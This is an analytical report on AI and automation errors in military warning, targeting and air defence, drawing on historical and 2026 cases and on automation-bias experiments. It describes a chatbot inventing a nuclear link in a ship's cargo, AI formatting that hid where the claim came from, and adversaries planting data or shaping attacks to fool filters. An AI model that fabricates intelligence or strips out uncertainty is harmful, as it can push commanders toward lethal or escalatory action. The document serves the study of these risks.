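Nothing on the screens marked the simulated attack of November 1979 as an exercise. AI creates more places where an exercise label can disappear. A program that extracts facts from messages may copy the number of missiles into a database but leave out the field that contains the word "exercise". A language model searching a large collection of documents may retrieve a paragraph from the middle of an exercise report when the notice that the events were fictional appears only on the first page.

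AI can also create a false alarm by treating old information as current. A map database may list a building as a barracks for years after the army has left, and software that ignores the date of each entry will treat an observation from ten years ago as equal to one from this morning. Rejecting every undated or old record would also discard many that were still correct, so somebody has to decide which kinds of place need to be checked again.

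In February 2026, American forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. It cites CNN's reporting that early findings of an investigation pointed to outdated information used in preparing the target list. CNN also reported that commanders had disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. This was a false target identification, the targeting equivalent of a false alarm.

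AI's role in the strike is much less certain. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence about public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that the platform did so.

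The evidence that old data was used is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI chose or recommended the target. Staff who compiled a list by hand from the same records could have made the same mistake. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need the date of the record and a log of what first proposed the site as a target. If CNN is right about the warning, somebody recognised the danger before the strike, but the people with the power to stop it did not act.

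### Invented details

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of a word, based on the text so far. Training on huge amounts of writing makes its sentences plausible, and therefore often true, but this process doesn't by itself check each sentence against a document. Where the sources leave a gap, the model may fill it with a detail that would fit, which engineers call hallucination. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the newest models invent less than older, cheaper ones but still make mistakes.

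An AI model can invent a detail that is hard to notice because it fits its surroundings. For example, a cargo list might include 40 vacuum pumps for a customer in Iran. Factories use such pumps to package food, and a nuclear programme can use them to enrich uranium. If an analyst asks whether the cargo might have a military purpose, a careful answer would mention both uses. But much of the published writing that mentions both Iran and vacuum pumps is about enrichment, so the model might state that as the pumps' purpose. The answer would seem to confirm a military purpose, although the analyst's question had partly prompted it by suggesting one.

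Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model documents and requiring it to cite them, but the model can still draw a false connection between true statements. One document might record that a ship stopped at a port, and another that a company near that port once sold parts to a weapons programme. A model could cite both correctly and conclude that the ship was carrying the company's parts. To catch the error, an analyst would have to check whether the documents supported the conclusion, as well as whether they existed.

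Summaries can also remove doubt a little at a time. "Equipment with possible nuclear uses" can become "nuclear-related equipment" in a shorter version and "nuclear components" in a headline. Each change looks like reasonable editing, but the headline presents a possible nuclear use as a certain one.

Widespread use can turn a rare error into a regular one. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the Pentagon has announced that more than 1.3 million personnel used its generative AI service, GenAI.mil, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million produced a false threat that somebody believed, 20 million prompts would produce 20 false alarms. That rate is hypothetical, and many of the prompts are presumably about office work, but even a low rate of fabrication could send commanders more false reports of rare events than true ones.

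Public tests do not yet show how often a model would mistake an ambiguous warning for an attack. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend what a state should do in 151 situations involving nuclear weapons, but they do not report separate results for ambiguous warnings.

An adversary could try to cause any of these errors by deceiving sensors or planting false information where software will collect it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). Staff who have seen many fakes may also doubt a true warning.

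### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

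In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. Hindustan Times adds that this intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme.

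The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard form of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft had already taken off. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped the operation. The ship continued on its voyage.

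| Who | What they had | What they did | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Intelligence on the manifest, and the chatbot's answer | Accepted the answer, had AI format it and sent it out | Passed it on |
| Commanders | A report in the usual format | Treated it as accurate and prepared an interception | Passed it on |
| Boarding teams and aircrews | Orders based on the report | Got ready; aircraft took off | No known chance to check it |
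| Officials who reviewed the case | The report and the intelligence behind it | Found the mistake and halted the operation | Caught it |

The analyst had the best early chance to catch the mistake, because the analyst knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot and could compare it with the intelligence on the manifest. Later readers had neither advantage. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first, because it helped to hide that the conclusion came from a chatbot, even though CNN does not describe it adding any false facts.

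Several of the five routes seem to have combined in this case. The chatbot misread or invented a detail about the cargo, and its use of two kinds of intelligence may have made the conclusion look corroborated. The finished report did not show where its claims came from. The officials who stopped the operation compared the report with the underlying intelligence, much as staff at Strategic Air Command compared a formatted warning with the sensor data in June 1980. Anyone who had only reread the report would have found nothing obviously wrong.

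One of CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said that the episode "almost started a war". The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because we can only guess whether China would have responded to a boarding with force. The Maritime Executive says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident with China, but calls the actual outcome a misuse of resources. A search of the ship would have revealed its cargo, but only after armed Americans had confronted a Chinese crew in the middle of a regional war.

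Important facts are still undisclosed. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying and did not report its destination. TechRadar lists other gaps, including exactly what material the chatbot misidentified, what checks anyone made before the report reached the boarding force, and whether the analyst knew the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

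Schuler does not explain what prompted the late review. If it was a routine step before any boarding, the military's safeguard worked, but dangerously late. If it happened only because one official had doubts, the military was lucky. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. Many news outlets have repeated the story, but they all draw on CNN's report, so they do not corroborate it.

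CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for how staff verify the tools' output. The three senators who wrote about Minab asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to information on both incidents and any others that have not become public.

### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

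Intelligence services turned ambiguous signs into alarming reports long before chatbots existed. In 1981 KGB head Yuri Andropov launched RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. Moscow sent its stations abroad lists of signs to look for, such as blood drives and unusual numbers of lit windows in government offices at night.

Most of these signs have ordinary explanations. Offices stay lit during a budget crisis, and hospitals collect blood all the time. The list was useful only if somebody knew how often each sign appeared when no attack was coming. Moscow sometimes knew little about everyday life in the West. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, his station had orders to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid.

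Gordievsky also described how the programme produced its own evidence. Officers abroad doubted that an attack was coming, but Moscow had asked for signs of one, so they reported what they found. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. The people who read the reports did not learn of the officers' private doubts, which were perhaps the most valuable information the officers had.

The Soviet Union also used a computer to judge the danger. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a KGB model that compared the two countries' strength using some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model set American power at 100. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45, and the KGB regarded anything below 40 as dangerously inferior. Soviet leaders feared that a weak position might tempt the United States to strike, though it was not evidence that an attack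 had begun.

The model had the same weakness as a classifier trained on imagined attacks. Its designers chose the factors and weights, and they had no nuclear attack to test the result against. An exact figure such as 45 could look like a measurement even though it was based on anxious assumptions.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Such an exercise can produce many of the signs on a list like RYaN's at once, including new message formats and changes in radio traffic. A system that scored each sign separately would count one exercise many times. Gordievsky recalled that during Able Archer Moscow sent its stations an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases.

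Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. The board based this partly on signs that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified documents, also considers the Soviet fear genuine and the risk serious.

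Simon Miles, who has used Soviet-bloc records, argues that the war scare is largely a myth. In his account, Warsaw Pact intelligence services were familiar with NATO's autumn exercises, RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983, and Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. An American intelligence estimate in May 1984 also judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, although the advisory board later criticised it as too confident.

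The two sides rely partly on different kinds of evidence. An air unit can go on alert as a precaution even if political leaders are not convinced an attack is coming, so the alert alone does not prove that Moscow expected one. Records showing that officials in Warsaw or East Berlin were calm also do not establish what a few ailing men in the Kremlin believed. Many of the Russian records that could resolve this are still closed.

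The Soviet alert could have been seriously dangerous even if Soviet leaders were not about to launch, because a false alarm can cause real military movements that the other side then detects. If General Perroots had responded to the alert by raising the readiness of his own forces, Soviet agents watching American bases would have had a real sign of preparation to report.

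## How can AI hide a real attack?

AI can hide an attack by giving its signal a low score. It can also miss an attack because an earlier filter discarded the signal before the AI received it. Either kind of miss may leave no record until the attack succeeds. Yet much of the interest in AI for missile warning is in reducing false alarms. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do this and to help distinguish real warheads from decoys, but software that rejects decoys will sometimes reject a warhead.

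### Signals unlike past attacks

Radars pick up more than their operators can examine. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that operators therefore filter out anything that does not fit the threats they expect. NORAD had set up its sensors to find long-range bombers and had also worked on finding cruise missiles, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. An attacker who used something else would have a better chance of getting through.

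A classifier learns what a launch looks like from its training data. The invented classifier that measured only brightness gave a score of 98 per cent to a typical launch with a brightness of 6. It would give only 12 per cent to a new missile with a cooler motor and a brightness of 3. Software that discarded everything scoring below 50 per cent would discard the new missile's launch.

New flight paths can also hide an attack. In DOD News' *General Says Countering Hypersonic Weapons Is Imperative* (2023), General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, called hypersonic weapons extremely difficult to detect, partly because their paths are unpredictable. Tracking software usually predicts an object's next position from its last few. If the software assumes a ballistic arc, a glider that keeps turning will repeatedly miss the predicted positions, and the software may split its path into fragments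 too short to count as a missile.

Retraining can make a blind spot permanent. Analysts label the tracks that reach them, and developers train the next version on those labels. If the software discards a launch, no analyst labels it, so the next version learns nothing from it. Checking a random sample of the discarded tracks would help, but real launches are so rare that the sample could easily miss them. If the software discarded a million tracks, including ten real launches, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Staff would do better to compare the software's output with launches they know about from other sources, such as public announcements and intelligence reports.

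### Attacks that resemble false alarms

An attacker has some control over how an attack looks, whereas sunlight and birds cause false alarms by accident. A country planning a surprise strike would want the other side's software to mistake the strike for a kind of harmless event that the software dismisses every day. Tests on archived false alarms can't measure this risk, because nothing in the archive was meant to deceive the software. A filter could keep every launch in the archive and still reject launches by an opponent who had learned what it ignores.

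Using two kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because the attacker has to fool both consistently. Secrecy can also help. In *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (White House, 2023), Joe Biden said that new rules for dealing with unidentified objects in American airspace would stay classified so that enemies could not use them to evade the country's defences. But secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking the rules for weaknesses.

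### What staff learn from false alarms and from silence

Frequent false alarms may lead staff to dismiss the next alarm. The Space Force's figure is 1,200 false alarms for every real event, so an operator who expects the next track to be false will nearly always be right, and may stop examining tracks properly. If a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but its operator wrongly dismisses one true alarm in ten, the chance of missing an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. This argument is based on ordinary experience, not on measurements of missile-warning crews.

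On this argument, a filter that removed most false alarms would help staff take the rest seriously. But staff who trusted the filter might then treat a screen with no alarms as evidence of safety. In the earlier example, silence from a sensor that missed 1 per cent of attacks lowered the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. Now suppose one attack in ten would use a new weapon, and the sensor would miss nine in ten of those. The overall miss rate is then about 10 per cent, and silence lowers the odds by a factor of only about ten. An officer who had seen only test results for older missiles would still rely on the factor of 100.

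### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar with its own interceptor missiles, was protecting the air base there but did not engage the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

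The Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only signals from that area, known as the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a confirmed Scud.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second on each tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind. At a Scud's speed, that error shifted the range gate by 687 metres, according to GAO.

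| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army office that maintained the software told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

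Engineers had designed the Patriot to run for a few hours at a time in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia it ran for days, against missiles flying at about Mach 5. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the US Army received their data, which showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Army officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit with simple arithmetic, but they assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long and didn't do the calculation.

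On 21 February the software office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents that record the software's arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, which fits GAO's date if it then took two days to reach Dhahran.

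The Patriot's computer was based on a 1970s design and did not use modern AI. The case is still relevant because many AI systems would receive their data through filters like the range gate. A classifier that received only signals from inside the gate, however accurate, could not have recognised the Scud because it would never have received the Scud's signal. The case also shows how a system can pass its tests and then fail when crews use it for longer, or against faster targets, than its designers expected.

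### Slow objects over North America, 2023

Before 2023, four Chinese surveillance balloons approached or crossed the United States without NORAD detecting them. Intelligence agencies identified them later by other means. In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), VanHerck called this a "domain awareness gap". Until the agencies told him about the balloons, NORAD's lack of detections had looked the same as if there had been no balloons.

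NORAD did detect a fifth balloon as it neared Alaska. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it entered American airspace on 28 January 2023. It then crossed the continent, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

NORAD's radars used "velocity gates" to remove slow objects so that clutter would not fill the screen. A balloon drifts at about the speed of the wind, so it can fall below the gate. In the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), VanHerck explained that NORAD had adjusted some gates to show smaller and slower objects. According to the Canadian testimony on openparliament.ca, a lower filter risks more false contacts, including birds and windblown dust.

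Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects, off Alaska, over Canada's Yukon and over Lake Huron. Biden later said that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He had no evidence that the number of objects in the sky had suddenly increased. A White House spokesman said that one reason for the extra detections was that "we're looking for more", according to a transcript published by CNN (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Unsatisfying answers about possibly ‘benign balloons’ leave congressional critics frustrated* reports that officials also admitted they might never find the wreckage. Biden's description may therefore be impossible to confirm.

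The old filter settings helped surveillance balloons pass unnoticed, and the new ones revealed three probably harmless objects, which American pilots shot down. The second error was milder than a false warning of attack, because VanHerck judged that none of the objects was a military threat. An unannounced balloon at an airliner's altitude is a hazard whoever owns it, and Biden ordered the shootdowns because the objects might endanger airliners and because he could not rule out spying.

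Staff tried to identify the objects before firing. On 11 February fighters went to inspect a radar contact over Montana, but they couldn't find it before dark, and the radar operators lost track of it. VanHerck thought it was probably the object that another crew shot down over Lake Huron the next day. Pilots who got close to the objects struggled to describe anything so small and slow from a fast jet. The new settings helped NORAD detect more objects, but didn't help it tell research balloons from surveillance balloons.

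Officials attributed the extra detections to radar settings and closer attention, not to modern AI. AI might do better than a simple speed cutoff, since it could weigh several features of a slow object before discarding it. NORAD already had a machine-learning program called Pathfinder, which combines military, commercial and other government data. VanHerck told reporters in 2021 that, before Pathfinder, staff left about 98 per cent of the data from NORAD's northern radars unanalysed, according to Defense Daily.

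In one test, NORAD ran Pathfinder on recorded data from a day in April 2015 when a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, to Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Learning to Track Low-Profile Aircraft* recounts that he landed in the grounds of the Capitol. No single sensor system had recognised the aircraft at the time, but Pathfinder detected it easily, according to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021). This is weak evidence, because NORAD knew what it was looking for and VanHerck did not report how many harmless objects Pathfinder flagged in the same data. NORAD's regional sectors were already using Pathfinder by March 2021, but NORAD still had to change its radar filters two years later.

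### Would a missed warning prevent nuclear retaliation?

In nuclear warning, much of the dispute over how bad it would be to miss a real attack is about whether enough weapons would survive to retaliate.

In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams argue that the United States must be able to launch its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. They expect a Russian attack to begin by disabling the satellites and command sites that would give warning of it. Russia could also destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground; the bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Lowther and Williams say the option is mainly meant to deter Russia, which could not be sure its warheads would hit anything but empty silos. If the United States gave up the option, Russia could fire, use satellites to see which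 silos had survived, and fire again.

Lowther and Williams were replying to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, who want to abolish the option. Montoya and Kemp used simulated Russian attacks from Montoya's thesis to estimate that at least 100 and perhaps 200 of the 400 US land-based missiles would survive a first strike. If so, the United States could wait until it was certain of the attack and still retaliate, without risking a launch on a false alarm.

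Lowther and Williams accept that destroying all the silos would be difficult today. They object that Russia may build more warheads, that it could attack in waves, and that the other nuclear forces are less safe than they look. The last objection matters most because submarines carry more than half of American nuclear warheads. Lowther and Williams call submarines survivable once they are deep in the ocean, but worry that new sensors will make them easier to find. The Department of Defense's *Minimum Deterrence SSBN Invulnerability* (2014) also warns that an enemy's future capabilities could invalidate the assumption that submarines at sea are safe.

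The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2021), a reprint of a 2020 report to Congress, keeps the ability to launch during an attack but says that American forces "do not rely on launch-under-attack". They are meant to withstand a first strike and give the President as much time as possible to decide. The report also rejects launch-on-warning and says the alert system puts certainty ahead of speed.

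If a warning system missed an attack, the country would still learn of it when the first warheads exploded. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a semi-automatic Soviet system, "Dead Hand", that was built to respond in this situation. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. A country with such a system has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. But it also depends on software to judge correctly that its leaders are dead.

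While its submarines at sea remain hard to find, the United States has a stronger case for reducing false alarms than for reducing missed attacks, because it could probably still retaliate after missing a warning. Lowther and Williams reply that layers of safeguards caught every past false alarm, but a fault shared by several layers could make them fail together. Their deterrence argument also works if the President would launch only on very strong evidence, provided Russia could not be sure that such evidence would come too late.

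China has more to lose by waiting. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that accurate American missiles could destroy its silos. China keeps only one of its six nuclear-missile submarines on patrol at a time, and they are much noisier than American ones. If a Chinese leader thought that launching by mistake was only twice as bad as waiting by mistake, launching would be justified at 67 per cent certainty of an attack, compared with 99 per cent if it were 100 times as bad. China also had just three early-warning satellites to provide evidence of an attack.

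Weak signals should still reach the staff who assess them. A leader can demand very strong evidence before launching while analysts keep examining doubtful tracks, since a false track takes only their time. Gaps in detection also carry risk. VanHerck told senators in March 2023 that his doubts about being able to warn of an attack raised the danger of escalation and of deterrence failing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

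### Why air defence cannot wait

An air defence crew has to stop the first strike, because responding afterwards can't save the people it kills, such as the soldiers at Dhahran. At Mach 5, a Scud covers about 100 kilometres a minute. If a radar first detects it 100 kilometres away, the crew has less than a minute to identify it and fire, since the interceptor also needs time to reach it. If the crew waited until it was certain, the missile would get through, just as it would if the crew had failed to notice it.

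Like the warship's captain in the earlier example, a crew can fire on weak evidence when a mistake would only waste an interceptor, but not when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied planes. Slower targets leave more time for caution. VanHerck could fire on his own authority at an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The unidentified objects of 2023 did neither, and they drifted slowly enough for officials to consult both governments first.

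Filter settings chosen for nuclear warning may be wrong for missile defence, and vice versa. If nuclear commanders and missile-defence crews share software that discards doubtful tracks to prevent false nuclear warnings, the crews may not see the first faint detections of a missile they could have intercepted.

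## Do people correct the machine or follow it?

Air defence crews have little time to question their equipment, and they have made fatal mistakes both when it was right and when it was wrong. In 1988 an American warship's crew shot down an airliner they took for a diving fighter, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. In 2003 Patriot crews fired at allied aircraft that their software had misclassified as missiles.

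Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. Writers often use the two disasters to illustrate these errors, but neither is a pure example.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the plane, which was carrying about 290 people. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used Aegis's recordings to reconstruct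 what the crew's consoles had displayed. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its air corridor and had transmitted only a civilian identification code.

The crew's first mistake was to label the aircraft an F-14 fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The ship's identification supervisor briefly received a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment accepted replies from one area at a time, and that area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military plane on the ground there.

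One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published flight schedule but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 28 kilometres away. Then the sailor relaying information about tracks began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his console would have shown it climbing. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", meaning he was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigators also considered a simpler mistake, that he read out the aircraft's falling range as its altitude.

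The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the people who gave it to him. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his adviser. He had already held his fire at 37 kilometres, the distance at which he had planned to shoot. He made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

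The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was diving had mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. But the investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report would at least have given the captain a reason to hesitate.

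*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. Crowe's account contradicts this. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to judge this themselves. Aegis displayed an altitude and a code, which the crew had to interpret. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time.

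The adviser never looked at the machine's data, so he was not choosing his colleague's answer over the machine's. The F-14 label also came partly from a machine, since it began with a real code that the supervisor matched to the wrong aircraft. The case is better evidence that people can repeat one another's mistakes than that they distrust computers.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that the battery had mistaken the plane for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so it looked to the Patriot crew like a missile aimed at them. Another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic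 missile. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns.

The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power, although its crew thought it was working (FlightGlobal, 2004). US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British report listed the rules of engagement among the key factors, along with the software's classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training.

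Automation bias means trusting a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, and the crews had little such evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. A crew with no second source and only seconds to act could not easily have disproved the machine's label.

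Enemy missiles were also rare, so even a few mistakes made up a large share of the crews' engagements. American Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two allied aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during the same period, so the Patriots shot down only about one in every 20,000 flights. But those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the errors to decisions that the Army and its contractors had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information was never added to the crews' training or procedures. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot units adopted a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Their training emphasised routine drills over judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people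 in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly aircraft.

Hawley found automation bias, but he warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. If an organisation teaches its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, a sceptical operator may have to break the rules to correct the software.

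### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Investigators study disasters, so they rarely learn how often crews in similar situations made the right decision. Experimenters can give people right and wrong advice at random and count the responses. Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

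Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they classified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. Some of these aircraft were partly hidden.

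After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the suggestion was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In about one case in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

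How people responded to AI depended on what they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most, but few participants were in that group, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

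| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed after advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Automation bias, all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
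| Automation bias, only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, as reported | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates and doesn't explain why they differ. The rates are 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets in its summary tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 per cent in its text. The table above uses the figures from the text because only those are broken down by type of adviser. Civilians changed their answers more often than cadets in both sets.

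The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted rates are more informative because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. Judging by these rates, civilians switched to the wrong answer in nearly one in five of those rounds, and cadets in about one in 12.

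The aversion figures are probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice, about 524 easy rounds should have included advice. The paper reports 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If the AI was right in about half of them, roughly 258 rounds had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. But if cadets started with the right answer as often as they did in practice, they had no reason to change it in about 200 of the 258. That leaves roughly 30 real rejections out of about 60 chances to correct a mistake. This estimate is rough, but it means the similar percentages for the two groups don't establish that both were equally averse to AI.

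The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is a good habit if the description is accurate. In this experiment the description did not help predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers gave right or wrong advice at random under both descriptions. An officer who relies on such assurances would be vulnerable to the mistake made with Patriot, where the people who trained the crews did not pass on the faults that testing had found.

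### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. All West Point cadets learn about AI and military decision-making. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, were more enthusiastic about its benefits, and were more sceptical that it is more accurate than people.

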